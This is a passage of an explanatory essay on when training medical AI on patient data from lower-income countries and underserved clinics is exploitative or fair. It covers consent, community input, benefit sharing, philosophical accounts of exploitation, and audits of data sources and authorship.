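# Fair and Exploitative Uses of Patient Data in Medical AI: Consent, Community Input and Benefit Sharing

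## How patients' data and other people's work become medical AI

Medical AI is software that learns from the records of earlier patients to do part of a clinician's work, such as spotting signs of tuberculosis on a chest X-ray. Those records (scans, notes, test results, voice recordings) are its training data. Hospital staff made, stored and interpreted most of them to treat patients, often years before any developer asked for a copy. A developer who wants them has to decide whose permission to seek, whether to involve the communities the patients come from, and what to give back. Critics say developers too often decide these things in their own favour, especially when the patients are poor or live in a lower-income country (one the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income).

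These tools are needed where radiologists are scarce. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,277 radiologists in Thailand, where hospitals take tens of millions of chest X-rays a year. *A perspective on AI implementation in medical imaging in LMICs* (Marey, Ambrozaite and colleagues, 2025) reports 60 in Tanzania for more than 58 million people. A program that read X-rays reliably could help patients whose scans no specialist will see. Much of the debate is therefore about the terms on which people build it.

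### One X-ray, from the clinic to the market

Suppose a patient with a cough goes to a hospital in Hanoi. A radiographer takes a chest X-ray, a radiologist reads it and writes a report, and the hospital saves both. The hospital collected this data to care for the patient, and using it for any other purpose is called secondary use.

*VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers gathered more than 100,000 chest X-rays from the digital archives of two of the city's large hospitals, Hospital 108 and Hanoi Medical University Hospital. Nine of the paper's 24 authors worked for VinBigData, a Vietnamese company. Each hospital's ethics committee, the body that must approve research on people before it starts (in the United States, an institutional review board or IRB), approved the project first. Such a committee normally requires informed consent, which is the agreement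 of a person who has heard what the research involves and is free to refuse. Both committees waived this requirement because the study used old images without changing anyone's care and the team had removed whatever identified the patients. The researchers could therefore use the X-rays without asking the patients.

The Ugandan project behind *PaliGemma-CXR* (2025), a model that interprets tuberculosis X-rays, instead collected new images from people with suspected tuberculosis at urban and rural hospitals. The ethics committee of Mengo Hospital in Kampala approved the study along with its consent and data sharing agreements, and the team sought a second approval from the Uganda National Council for Science and Technology. More than a year of work produced 1,835 images. Consent is only one reason this total is smaller than Hanoi's, since the Ugandan team looked for one kind of patient and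 the Hanoi team could draw on existing archives. Still, the difference in size shows why developers find old records so attractive.

After the waiver, the data are de-identified, which means removing or altering details so that nobody can reasonably work out who a person is. Besides the picture, a medical scan file contains the patient's name, date of birth and hospital number, and the date of the scan. In Hanoi, a script deleted these entries or replaced them with random values, a second program erased any writing in the picture itself, and people checked the results by eye before the images left the hospitals' systems. Ten readers also checked the whole set and removed a small number of images that still contained private text.

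A de-identified X-ray is still a picture of somebody's body. Marey and colleagues cite evidence that standard image software can infer a patient's race from a chest X-ray, scoring above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Race alone does not reveal the patient's name. For fairness, the larger effect of de-identification is that it removes the link to the patient. Whoever holds the released copy cannot tell her how her X-ray was used, send her a share of any benefits, or find her image if she wants it deleted.

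An anonymous X-ray is of little use for training until somebody records what it shows. Annotation, or labelling data by hand so that a model can learn from it, is slow, skilled work. Seventeen Vietnamese radiologists, each with at least eight years' experience, annotated 18,000 of the Hanoi images. They drew rectangles around 22 kinds of abnormality and chose among six overall labels, including tuberculosis. Three radiologists read each of the 15,000 training images, for a total of 45,000 readings, and five contributed to labelling each of the 3,000 test images. Nguyen and colleagues list the cost of physician annotation among the main obstacles to building such a collection. Fifteen of the paper's authors came from hospital radiology departments, so specialists could still be identified at this stage, unlike the patients.

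Developers can get labels more cheaply by taking them from existing medical reports. At Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok, Chamveha and colleagues used language software to extract diagnoses from reports that radiologists had written for ordinary patients between 2010 and 2019. Chest radiologists then corrected the errors. In a project like this, the hospital supplies both the images and a decade of expert judgement, which it has already paid its doctors for.

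Training turns the labelled images into a model, a very large set of adjustable numbers that convert a picture into a score for each disease. The Thai team had 874,858 X-rays and used all but the test images to develop its model. Its software took ten training images at a time, compared the model's scores with the labels, and adjusted the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It went through the whole training set ten times, so each training image contributed to ten of the several hundred thousand adjustments, and every adjustment started from the result of the one before.

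A patient's data is hard to remove from a trained model because no single number in the model belongs to one patient. If a hospital deletes her image from its archive, the model doesn't change. The sure way to remove her data's influence is to retrain the model without it, which costs money and doesn't affect copies that other people already have.

Copies of the Hanoi images spread through PhysioNet, an online archive of medical research data. Anyone who downloads them must promise to use them only for science and teaching, not to pass them on, and not to try to identify any patient or hospital. Yet Nguyen and colleagues encourage the same users to release the models they make, so what a model has learned from the restricted images may still circulate.

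Patient data can also receive less ethical review when it is reused. For *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), researchers working under the rules of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore used the Hanoi images with others from Stanford University. Those rules do not count secondary research on anonymised data as research on human subjects, so the team sought no further approval. Committees in Hanoi had reviewed the collection of the images, but no committee reviewed this use of them. It is also not always possible to find out who has used a dataset. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of X-ray models, found the Hanoi collection among the listed sources of one model, CheXficient. The developers of the other models reported no such use, but they had drawn on large web collections and non-public data that outsiders could not fully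 check. The auditors were concerned that models might have seen test data in advance, but a hospital trying to trace its own patients' images would face the same difficulty.

The Thai model is part of a product, Inspectra CXR version 5. Three of the paper's six authors work for Perceptra, a Bangkok company, and two others belong to Siriraj's radiology department. The model's average score was 0.970 on 5,992 cases from 13 hospitals across Thailand, compared with 0.994 on images from Siriraj. In earlier research, the team had found that models trained on other populations lose accuracy on Thai patients and that training on Thai images closes much of the gap. Local X-rays are therefore scarce, and a developer cannot simply replace them with images from California. This gives a hospital bargaining power if it negotiates before handing over its images.

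Whoever trained the model normally controls it and sells access to it, unless a contract provides otherwise. The buyers are hospitals, screening programmes and health ministries, whose clinicians use the model. Sale is usually the first step that brings in revenue, and it comes long after the patient's involvement has ended. The hospital that supplied the images may also have no further involvement until it buys access.

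### Where the critics' words come from

The complaint about this arrangement is older than AI. Researchers in Arizona reused blood samples from members of the Havasupai Tribe for studies they had not agreed to, and doctors in Baltimore grew a lasting cell line from the tumour of Henrietta Lacks, a Black cancer patient, without asking her. Several terms that critics now use against AI developers come from discussions of this kind of medical and social research.

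*Community-Engaged Research With Indigenous Communities to Improve Elder Health and Well-Being* (Lewis, 2021) uses the term "helicopter research" for past studies of tribal communities in which researchers arrived, gathered data, left, and never told the community how they had used it. A definition quoted in *Community 101 for researchers*, a training programme for work with Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, also describes a researcher who "never again has contact with the tribe". In global health, the same conduct is often called "parachute research". *Helicopter research* (Nguah and Lartey, 2024), an editorial by two Ghanaian medical academics, uses both terms for research in which a better-resourced partner works in a poorer partner's territory, exports the data and publishes the findings with little or no input from the people there.

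The less familiar term "postal research" comes closer than "parachute research" to describing the work of a company that can receive a hospital's archive over the internet. *Barriers to sustainable health research leadership in the Global South* discusses both terms and describes postal research as partners in poorer countries collecting data or samples and sending them to partners in richer ones. Both practices belong to what the health researchers Costello and Zumla called the "semi-colonial" model. *What makes working together work?* summarises this model as one in which outsiders dominate the agenda, ties to national institutions are slight, and the results go mainly to international outlets.

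Database staff use "data extraction" to mean copying records out of a system, but critics mean something closer to mining. In *Time to end parachute science*, Odeny and Bosurgi (2022), writing as editors of *PLOS Medicine*, call parachute science an "extractive practice" because researchers take data and samples without properly acknowledging the local expertise and infrastructure they rely on.

The fullest theory of extraction is data colonialism, which the media and communication scholars Couldry and Mejias set out in *Data colonialism* (2018) and developed in *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019). It holds that large-scale taking of data from people with little power repeats the pattern of colonial resource extraction. Couldry and Mejias (2019) insist that they do not mean this as a metaphor. Colonisers took land and resources, made the taking look normal, and so supplied the growth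 of capitalism. Couldry and Mejias argue that companies now do the same with human life by turning it into data. Their examples were social media, logistics, data brokers and ride-hailing, and they hardly mentioned hospitals.

Couldry and a colleague later extended the argument to medicine, warning in an article quoted on the Berkman Klein Center's *Big Tech's latest moves raise health privacy fears* that the health sector could become "a New World of exploitation". In radiology, Marey and colleagues have since used the phrase "AI colonialism" for the risk to communities that have supplied data and received little of the value. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health* (Couture, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 243 articles and found a recurring worry that institutions in rich countries would analyse health data from lower-income countries, which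 would neither control its use nor benefit from it. These are mostly fears about what could happen, and the review does not count actual cases. The comparison with colonial rule is itself disputed.

According to *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, the term "ethics dumping" emerged in 2013 in Horizon 2020, the European Union's research funding programme. The European Commission used it for European organisations that conduct research abroad in ways that Europeans would not accept on ethical grounds at home. The term is modelled on dumping in trade, where a large firm sells cheaply in a foreign market to drive out local competitors. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor (2024), in *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence*, extend it to developers and regulators who push ethical responsibilities onto users who lack the means to meet them.

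In the older sense, which is the useful one for the collection of X-rays, the charge needs evidence that the developer did abroad what a committee at home would have refused. This test would clear some criticised projects. Stanford's review board waived consent for CheXpert, the university's own collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays, much as the Hanoi committees did for theirs. A waiver for old, de-identified images therefore doesn't prove a double standard.

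Nguah and Lartey note that helicopter research also happens within a single country wherever the two sides are unequal, and The Transmitter's *The perils of parachute research* reports that scholars now speak of "domestic helicopter research" in disadvantaged communities of wealthy nations. In the United States, the issue arises at community health centers, nonprofit clinics that mainly serve people on low incomes, many of them from minority groups. The country has 1,512 such organisations, which care for up to one in seven Americans and up to one in three in rural areas, according to Healthcare Innovation's *NACHC, eClinicalWorks Partner to Advance AI at Community Health Centers* (2025). Developers want these clinics' records too, and a patient in rural Mississippi may have as little say over a model as a patient in Hanoi. Martinez-Hollingsworth, in *From Data Extraction To Collaboration*,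 writes that the clinics have "long memories of being studied, measured, and left behind", and fears that companies will take data from a public commons and sell products back at a premium.

In a hypothetical case, a company in a rich country wants 200,000 chest X-rays from public hospitals in a lower-income country to build a tool that screens for tuberculosis. The hospitals took the X-rays to treat their patients, and their radiologists wrote the reports that would supply most of the training labels. The company would own the finished tool, and the hospitals might have to pay to use it.

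## Telling an exploitative project from a fair one

A critic may call the project in the invented X-ray case exploitative even if the company breaks no law and the hospitals sign willingly and gain a tuberculosis tool they did not have before. Most philosophers accept that exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone, but they disagree about what makes an advantage unfair, and whether the critic is right depends on the answer. The choice of account matters to an ethics committee because a project can pass on one and fail on another.

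### Deals that help both sides

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in a 1996 book that people can be exploited in deals they agree to and gain from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives a standard example, in which a hiker lost in the desert pays a stranger $1,000 for a bottle of water. She values her life above $1,000, so the purchase leaves her better off than no deal would, and the stranger neither lied to her nor caused her thirst. He still took unfair advantage of her, because she did worse than she would have with a fair deal.

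For Wertheimer, a fair deal is one that would be struck in a competitive market where neither side has information the other lacks and neither is under undue pressure. As an invented example, suppose hospitals would spend $100,000 in staff time to find, de-identify and copy a set of X-rays, and a company would pay up to $1 million for them. Any price between those amounts leaves both sides better off and splits a total gain of $900,000 between them. If the company pays $120,000, the hospitals gain $20,000 and the company gains $880,000.

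Even a split that lopsided does not prove exploitation. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she takes about 99.9% of the gain from buying the water, and nobody thinks she is exploiting the stranger. Wertheimer would ask instead what the hospitals could have got if several developers had been bidding and the hospitals had known what their archive was worth. If the bids would have reached $400,000, the company paid less than a third of the fair price, and could do so only because the hospitals had no other buyer.

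Competition can also hurt the seller. If fifty countries have similar archives and all want a buyer, the market price falls towards the $100,000 that copying costs, and by Wertheimer's standard the hospitals would have no complaint. Kuyumcuoğlu, in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, notes that the philosopher Ruth Sample finds the standard too conservative for this kind of reason. Sample argues that a person who profits from someone's unmet basic needs, without ensuring that they are met, fails to respect that person. Her view better fits the intuition about poor hospitals, but it is hard to translate into the terms of a deal. Someone who buys one apple from a poor trader does not owe her a year's living, and it is similarly unclear which of a hospital's many needs the buyer of one dataset must meet.

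Another approach is to ask what price rational bargainers would agree on. The mathematician John Nash's solution is the price at which the product of the two sides' gains is largest. If a dollar matters equally to both, they split the gains evenly, which gives a price of $550,000 in the invented case. But the solution takes each side's starting position as given. A traveller who has just lost her money to a burglar may have to sell her phone to the only buyer around. The burglary lowers the least she will accept, and so lowers the "fair" price. A hospital that has gone without funds for decades bargains from a similar position.

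*'Relief of oppression'*, which applies Wertheimer's account to a long-running study of sexually transmitted disease, explains that the fairness of a division must be judged before anyone knows the actual benefits. Many models never reach a market, so a hospital that accepted a decent fee has not been wronged if the tool later makes a fortune, and a company that imposed bad terms is not excused if the tool fails. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson holds that an exploiter must believe, or be negligent in failing to believe, that the gains wrong the other party. On this view, if both sides sign poor terms in ignorance and neither is negligent, the deal is unfair but neither side is an exploiter. A company that has privately valued the archive and let the hospital think it worthless cannot claim such ignorance.

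Wertheimer admitted that the standard of fairness is "notoriously difficult to specify", but his account establishes that patients' consent and benefit are not enough to make a project fair.

### Benefits for the community that hosts the research

Research ethics had a way to tell exploitative projects from fair ones before AI developers sought hospital data. Under the "reasonable availability" rule, if a study in a poor country shows that a treatment works, the sponsor must make it reasonably available to people there afterwards. The rule was meant to stop companies from testing drugs on poor people solely to benefit rich ones. The US National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC) noted that several international organisations and national regulators had been moving towards such post-trial duties.

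At a US National Institutes of Health workshop in Malawi in March 2001, some participants attacked the rule. More than 30 researchers from Africa and the United States proposed an alternative, called "fair benefits", in *Science* in 2002. They argued that the rule is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, because it secures a particular benefit but not necessarily a fair amount. According to Mantell's report for the news site SciDev.Net, they wanted communities themselves to decide whether they would receive enough during and after the research. Benefits could include treatments, training for health workers, better medical facilities and jobs.

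The argument was about cases like the Thai trial of Havrix, a hepatitis A vaccine that was not especially useful to the Thai population. The reasonable availability standard would count against the trial. Reidar Lie, whose talk in Malawi led to the fair benefits approach, argues in *The Fair Benefits Approach Revisited* (2010) that the trial was still justified if it was the most prudent way for the country to use its resources to build infrastructure for its own health priorities.

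The two standards would give different results for the X-ray company in the invented example. Under reasonable availability, the company would have to offer its tuberculosis tool to the country that supplied the images. It could comply and still keep nearly all the value, or comply with a tool that hospitals without reliable electricity cannot run. If it instead used the images to build a program for finding early lung cancer in wealthy smokers, reasonable availability would block the project, even if the hospitals would gladly have accepted training and new scanners in return. Under fair benefits, the hospitals and their communities could decide whether to accept that exchange.

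The framework has a flaw that is worse for data than for drug trials. As *Benefit sharing* explains, benefits should be proportional to the risks and burdens of taking part. A volunteer in a vaccine trial gives blood and time and accepts some risk to health. A patient whose ten-year-old X-ray is copied from an archive gives no time and bears little risk, so strict proportionality would entitle her to almost nothing, however valuable the archive is.

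The philosophers Alex London and Kevin Zollman argued that the approach was either too vague to use or inconsistent. Lie has since agreed with them that it is a mistake to look only at how a project divides benefits among those involved, or to divide those benefits by contribution. Lie writes that judging research is unlike working out a fair price for a plumber, because research exists to produce useful knowledge. A project can share its proceeds generously and still waste the time of a country's few radiologists on a question that matters little there. London had already complained in *Justice and the Human Development Approach to International Research* (2005) that the debate avoided broad questions of social justice because narrow ones seemed easier to handle.

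Lie continues to defend the original point that a project can be worthwhile for a country without giving it the product, which seems right. But letting the community's negotiators decide what is fair will not make the result fair if they are as weak as the hospitals were in the pricing example.

### Where the wrong may lie in the system

Wertheimer distinguished justice, which concerns the situation people are in before they deal with each other, from exploitation, which concerns the deal. On structural accounts, the wrong lies at least partly in that earlier situation. The political theorist Maeve McKeown considers exploitation structural when social systems limit the options of disadvantaged groups to the advantage of more powerful ones. This can happen even if no single company behaves badly.

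In their theory of data colonialism, Couldry and Mejias object to a wider order that a fairer price for one dataset would not change. The philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli uses a related term, "digital bioprospecting". Bioprospecting is the search for plants, microbes and genes that a company can turn into products, often in poor countries with many species. The comparison suits X-rays. A single image, like a single leaf, is worth almost nothing until somebody pools and screens thousands of them. No patient could therefore bargain for a meaningful price, even if the company asked every one of them.

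Many fair deals can also add up to a bad result. Imagine a hundred hospitals that each sell their archives at a decent price. The models, the engineers and the experience of building such tools accumulate in a few companies abroad, and each year the hospitals become less able to build their own. Under Wertheimer's method, none of the hundred contracts would count as unfair.

Structural accounts of exploitation can condemn too much. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski gives the case of a contractor who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The contractor profits from an injustice without exploiting anybody. Similarly, a company does not exploit people merely by buying data in a formerly colonised country. If every such purchase counted as exploitation, the term could not help a ministry choose between two bidders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes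 that social systems make some groups vulnerable, but particular people and firms take advantage of that vulnerability. A structural critic therefore still has to show who gained and how.

There is little direct evidence on this. In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 AI experts from 10 countries, who consistently described AI development as extractive, with companies taking data and cultural knowledge without meaningful consent. The interviews record experts' beliefs about AI in general and do not measure how often such taking happens in medicine.

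*Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health* (Kakraba, Agyemang and Srivastav, 2026) uses the strongest wording, describing an "apartheid" of health data ownership. It argues that companies and institutions in the North own and patent models trained on data from patients in the South, whose communities get no credit, payment or meaningful access. Its main example is a trial in Kenya of an assistant for clinicians that ran on OpenAI's models. Across nearly 40,000 patient visits, diagnostic errors fell by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. Kakraba and colleagues write that the patients' data went to OpenAI's servers to train and refine its models, but they cite no source for this. The example depends on this claim, because if the records trained the models, Kenyan patients helped to make a product that they do not own. If the servers only processed the records to give advice, the patients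 received a service, and the complaint is about dependence.

The charge of "apartheid" is best read as a position. Apartheid was a legal order that gave people different rights according to race, so unequal ownership alone does not justify the word. Its users would need a large sample of actual contracts naming who holds the models, the patents and the income. They would also need to compare these with contracts in rich countries, because patients in Boston do not usually own a share of the models trained on their scans either. If hospitals in Nairobi regularly got worse terms than hospitals in Boston for similar data, the charge would have real support. The perspective article by Kakraba and colleagues gives examples, which are not enough to settle the question.

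### If it is acceptable to do nothing

Nobody would blame the company if it had never contacted these hospitals, so it seems strange to blame it for making a deal that left them somewhat better off. This reasoning relies on what philosophers call the non-worseness claim, which holds that making a deal cannot be morally worse than staying away if one party had every right to stay away and the deal benefits both sides, with their consent and at nobody else's expense.

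Most writers on exploitation, including Wertheimer, doubt the claim that underpaying hospitals for patient data is no worse than ignoring them. One reply is that the right to refuse a deal does not include the right to make it on any terms. A landlord may leave a room empty, but may not charge a tenant extra because of her religion, even if she would pay. Another reply is that if the claim is true, ignoring the hospitals may be more blameworthy than people thought.

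The non-worseness claim often cannot justify a deal over old medical records, because its conditions are not met. In Hanoi, for instance, only the hospitals agreed, not the patients. A deal can also harm people outside it. An exclusive licence would shut out a local university that wanted to train its own model, and Couture and colleagues found writers who warn that health data can expose a group to discrimination, including members who took no part in the research.

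The philosopher Allen Wood pointed out that preventing an exploitative deal may leave the weaker party with something worse than exploitation. Refusing a bad offer helps if the company has room to improve it, as a company that stands to gain $880,000 would. If the company can offer little more, refusal ends the project. So before an ethics committee rejects a project as unfair, it also needs to work out whether the company could offer better terms.

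### The harm of leaving people out

In *Global healthcare fairness* (2022), Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues, who include researchers in Uganda, Nicaragua, the Philippines and Boston, argue for sharing more data. They say that medicine has long drawn its knowledge from a few rich countries, and that models trained on the same narrow base will serve everyone else badly. They cite a program for reading breast cancer slides that reflected patients' ethnicity instead of the biology of their tumours, because hospitals stained their slides differently and one hospital had more Black patients than most. In their view, strict rules on sharing would make this problem worse, because poor countries could not afford to comply with them as rich countries can, and their patients would be kept out of the datasets.

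Supporters of wider data sharing also think the danger to privacy is smaller than people fear. Researchers have trained neural networks to recognise that two chest X-rays belong to the same patient, even when they were taken years apart. But matching two images does not reveal the patient's name unless one of them comes with identifying details. Seastedt and colleagues searched five years of coverage in more than 10,000 US media outlets and found 186 stories about re-identification. Only 23 discussed an actual case, and none of those involved health data.

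This is decent evidence that known cases are rare. It is weaker evidence about unknown ones, because a patient whose insurer quietly identified her would have nothing to report, and the search covered only the United States. Seastedt and colleagues concede that no data yet directly support the central claim, that regulation shuts poorer countries out. There is better evidence that being left out causes harm, such as the Thai team's experience with models trained elsewhere.

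A critic of exploitation can accept nearly all of Seastedt and colleagues' argument against limiting data sharing for the sake of privacy, because a project can protect privacy perfectly and still operate on very unfair terms. Including a population in a dataset may make a tool more accurate for them without giving them access to it. Some writers in Couture and colleagues' review also use "digital colonialism" for the opposite of extraction, where developers use only rich countries' data and the resulting software recommends treatments that patients elsewhere cannot get. Critics who want poor countries' data left alone therefore sometimes use the same term as critics who want the data included.

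Unfair terms can cause people to withhold data. *Rethinking benefit sharing in collaborative human genetic research from an Afrocommunitarian perspective* links some of the reluctance to share samples in African genomics to fear of exploitation by richer countries. *Advancing good governance in data sharing and biobanking* calls refusals to share a danger to global health, and describes how an earlier appeal to collective security failed because countries that gave samples and data were not rewarded. This evidence gives people who want more sharing a practical reason to want fair terms.

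Seastedt and colleagues leave "society" to decide how much risk is acceptable, though they want labourers, the urban poor, Indigenous people and others to sit on the bodies that govern health data. In *What constitutes equitable data sharing in global health research*, Evertsz, Bull and Pratt (2023) insist that people in lower-income countries must help define fair sharing. Their review of what such people have said in print since 2015 drew on 26 articles. A company could not cite Seastedt and colleagues to justify taking the data without paying, because they call patients' stewardship of their own data a fundamental right and favour heavy penalties for commercial use of identifiable records without consent.

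### Six questions, and two versions of one project

These accounts of exploitation disagree in theory but work together fairly well in practice. Wertheimer's account is the most helpful on knowledge, choice and price. The fair benefits debate is the most helpful on who decides and what the work is for, and the structural accounts are the most helpful on what happens afterwards.

1. Will the patients and hospitals be better off than with no project, going by what the contract promises?
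2. Did those who agreed know roughly what the data were worth, and could they have refused or gone elsewhere?
3. Would a well-informed hospital in the company's own country accept the same terms?
4. Did the communities the data come from have a say in what counts as a benefit?
5. Does the project serve a health need there, directly or through what it leaves behind, and is it a sensible use of scarce staff?
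6. Afterwards, will local institutions be more able to build such tools themselves, or less?

In an invented version of the tuberculosis project, the health ministry negotiates for all the hospitals at once. It hires an independent adviser to value the archive and invites a rival bid. People who have had tuberculosis join the talks and ask for a tool that works on the old X-ray machines in district clinics, and the company agrees to build one and let public hospitals use it free. The licence is not exclusive, so a national university can train its own models on the same images, and the company takes on two of the university's engineers for the length of the project. The ethics committee waives individual consent for the old images, and the hospitals publicise an opt-out, so they may use a patient's images unless she objects. This version passes on all six questions. Kakraba and colleagues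 would still want local institutions to co-own the model and communities to hold a veto, and they could fairly say the project does less than it might on question 6.

In the other invented version, everybody consents. The company approaches each hospital separately and pays each a small fee above the cost of copying. Staff trace the patients, explain the project honestly, and collect a signature for every image. The ministry signs too. The hospitals get the finished tool free for one year and at the market price after that, so they gain something and the project passes question 1. But the company has an internal estimate of the archive's value that no hospital has seen, and no hospital knows what the others were paid. The contract gives the company sole use of the images for ten years. The company designed the tool for screening migrants in rich countries, so it needs digital machines that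 most of the country's clinics lack. Nobody asked the patients what would be useful. The project collects far more signatures than the version that passes, but it fails questions 2 to 6.

An ethics committee that receives this second version can send the contract back instead of rejecting it. The company stands to gain far more than it is paying, so the committee can ask for the valuation, a joint negotiation, an end to the exclusive licence and a tool that runs on the clinics' own machines.

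## Checking who supplies the data and who gains

The six questions are easiest to answer if you have the contract, but journalists, patients' groups and even health ministries often don't. A charge as broad as data colonialism also covers more contracts than anyone could read. People without the contracts can still audit a project, or a whole field, by counting where the patients live, where the authors and owners work, where the product is sold, and who had a say in the design.

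A single count can mislead. In both invented versions of the X-ray project, all 200,000 images come from the same lower-income country, so telling which version is fair requires counting who builds the tool, who can use it and who helped to design it.

### Eleven companies that listen for illness

The closest thing to a full audit of this kind covers companies whose software analyses voice recordings for signs of illness, known in the trade as vocal biomarkers. The usual targets are Alzheimer's disease, type 2 diabetes and depression. In *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*, Yuhan, Swain and colleagues (2026) approached 27 companies on the registry of the Bridge2AI-Voice Consortium, a US government-funded project that builds standard voice datasets. Eleven took part and 16 did not answer two messages. Between February and May 2025, the researchers interviewed one representative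 of each participating company by video for up to half an hour about recruitment, consent, pay, ethics review and where the participants lived. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately and settled their differences with a senior colleague. Ten of the eleven companies have their head offices in rich countries, and the other is Argentine.

Yuhan and colleagues write that four companies collected data in lower-income countries, but their table marks five. The additional one is company G, which has most of its sites in Europe and North America. The companies are identified only by letter to keep them anonymous.

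| Company | Head office | Where it recorded people in lower-income countries | Pay | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | United States | India, four African countries | In the US, from $25 to a few hundred dollars | University partners' boards and a commercial board |
| D | Argentina | Latin America, Kenya, Egypt, Ethiopia, Philippines | Meals and transport only | None of its own |
| F | United States | Colombia, India, Pakistan | None | In some countries but not others |
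| G | Australia | Not named | None | University |
| I | Canada | India, with Africa and South America in progress | A few dollars a day in India, much more in the US | For every study |

Company A has the largest imbalance. It reported about 50,000 research participants in India and 10,000 across the four African countries, compared with fewer than 1,000 in Europe. Its representative said it had made several products from its research data.

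Yuhan and colleagues conclude that companies collect voice recordings in poorer countries while aiming mainly at buyers in richer ones, and they call this "digital bioprospecting", a term from Leonelli. Their evidence is better on where the recordings come from than on where the products are sold. Both remarks they quote about markets come from company I, which plans to launch first in Canada and has registered its app as a medical device there. They quote nothing about where company A sells. Company D reports 32 clients in Latin America, the United States, Europe, Africa and Oceania, so it fits the pattern badly.

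The evidence for a contrast in pay also comes mostly from company I, whose representative said that participants in India received "a few dollars a day" and Americans would get "a lot more". Company F paid nobody, and thought that Indian ethical codes forbade payment. But some participants in rich countries got nothing either. Company B could not legally pay people in France, and company G offered them "the joy of participating". Whether a few dollars a day is fair depends on local wages and how much participants have to do, which the interviews do not cover.

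Two of the eleven companies had sought no ethics review of their own. Company D left formal review to its partners, which included hospitals and universities abroad, and used an internal committee for its consent process. Company J, an American business that screens workers' mental health, planned to get approval through a future university partner. Its founder asked the interviewer, "So what's IRB?" The company had already recorded people in Greece and the United States as a compulsory part of occupational health checks, so one of the two clearest lapses in oversight happened in rich countries. Company I had obtained approval for every study, so an auditor who checked only for an ethics certificate would have passed it without learning how little it paid Indian participants.

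Four companies described structured work with patients or advocacy groups, four said they hoped to do it, and three had none. The representative of company C wanted to see more "giving back to the people who contribute their data". Yuhan and colleagues report only these totals, so readers can't tell whether the companies recording people in India and Africa were among the four that involved patients. In *Using voice and speech data in healthcare*, Malo, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues (2026) mapped articles in the ethical debate about voice data by country and found 27 from the United States, two from India and none from Africa.

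Eleven interviews are too few to show how common these practices are. The consortium's network probably attracted companies that already talk to academics and ethicists, so the 16 that did not respond may do worse. The representatives described their own companies' conduct, and nobody checked their accounts. Several of the researchers also belong to the consortium, which wants to set standards for the companies they interviewed.

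An outsider who repeated the audit without interviews would learn little. In *Voice is the New Blood*, Blatter, Gallois and colleagues (2025) read the websites of 25 voice companies as they stood in early 2023. Seventeen (68%) did not describe the data behind their software, and only one explained thoroughly how it had collected its recordings.

### Datasets and authors in published research

Academic research is easier to audit, because a paper normally names its data and its authors' employers. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* (Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz, 2026) reviewed 46 studies that used AI to predict deaths around birth, and counted datasets by origin and publications by author affiliation. Africa supplied seven datasets and one publication, Asia 21 and 12, Europe six and 18, and North America six and 14. Institutions in Europe and North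 America produced 32 of the 46 papers, mostly with other regions' data.

The direction of that gap is credible, but its size is doubtful. The review credits South America with one publication but describes three by a recurring group of Brazilian authors. Its discussion also states that 69.6% of the studies used datasets from Europe and North America, but that is the share of papers by authors there (32 of 46). The share that used datasets from those regions is 26% (12 of 46). The mistake would wrongly suggest that these researchers neglected poorer countries' data, when by the review's own count they relied on it.

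Another review, *Data science and artificial intelligence for maternal, newborn and child health*, covers 52 studies about Africa and finds a much smaller gap. It reports that African authors did not lead most of the studies, but its country figures add up to about 24 first authors in Africa and 27 elsewhere, including 12 in Ethiopia and 13 in the United States.

The imbalance looks larger for chronic diseases. *Harnessing data science to control non-communicable diseases in Africa* reports that African institutions and agencies paid for 19 of 66 funded studies, and that 15% of the studies had a first or corresponding author based in Africa. An older and broader count by López, Rico-Olarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for transforming health ecosystems in low- and middle-income countries*, found that 64 of 129 AI studies about lower-income countries had authors at American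 institutions and 25 had authors at British ones.

Clinical researchers had this habit before AI researchers did. *Assessing patterns of authorship of low- and middle-income countries* examined 275 papers from cancer trials that ran in both rich and middle-income countries. In 109 of them (40%), no author came from a middle-income country, although patients there had taken part.

Treating all lower-income countries as one group can hide inequalities between them. Cleland, Rwiza and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries*, reviewed 81 studies of software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. In 77% of them the first author worked in a lower-income country, but researchers had done most of the studies in India, China and Thailand. Only seven took place in sub-Saharan Africa, and only one of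 those, a trial in Rwanda, had a first author at an African institution. In that trial, patients who immediately received the software's result and a referral were more likely to attend the eye clinic.

The same pattern appears in surgery on a larger scale. Duraisaminathan Valli, Tingle and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries*, found 475 studies, of which 305 came from China and five from low-income countries, the World Bank's poorest group. Twelve described software in use on real patients, and only one of those, the same Rwandan eye trial, was in a low-income country. An auditor should therefore count by country, or at least by the World Bank's narrower income groups.

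A high count of authors in poorer countries doesn't prove that patients there benefit either. Gorijavolu, Armengol de la Hoz and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Open Health Data*, studied papers that cite MIMIC, a free database of intensive care records from one Boston hospital. Authors in lower-income countries, a group that includes China, were 41.8% of all authors and 43.8% of first authors. These researchers gain publications and experience from a rich city's data, but they build their models on records of insured, urban Americans who may be very unlike the patients in their own hospitals. Gorijavolu and colleagues suspect that many computer scientists use MIMIC only as a convenient way to test their methods.

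### Missing more often than mined

Most of these reviews started with research about poorer countries. Counts that cover all medical AI give a different picture, because most medical AI uses no data from the poorest countries.

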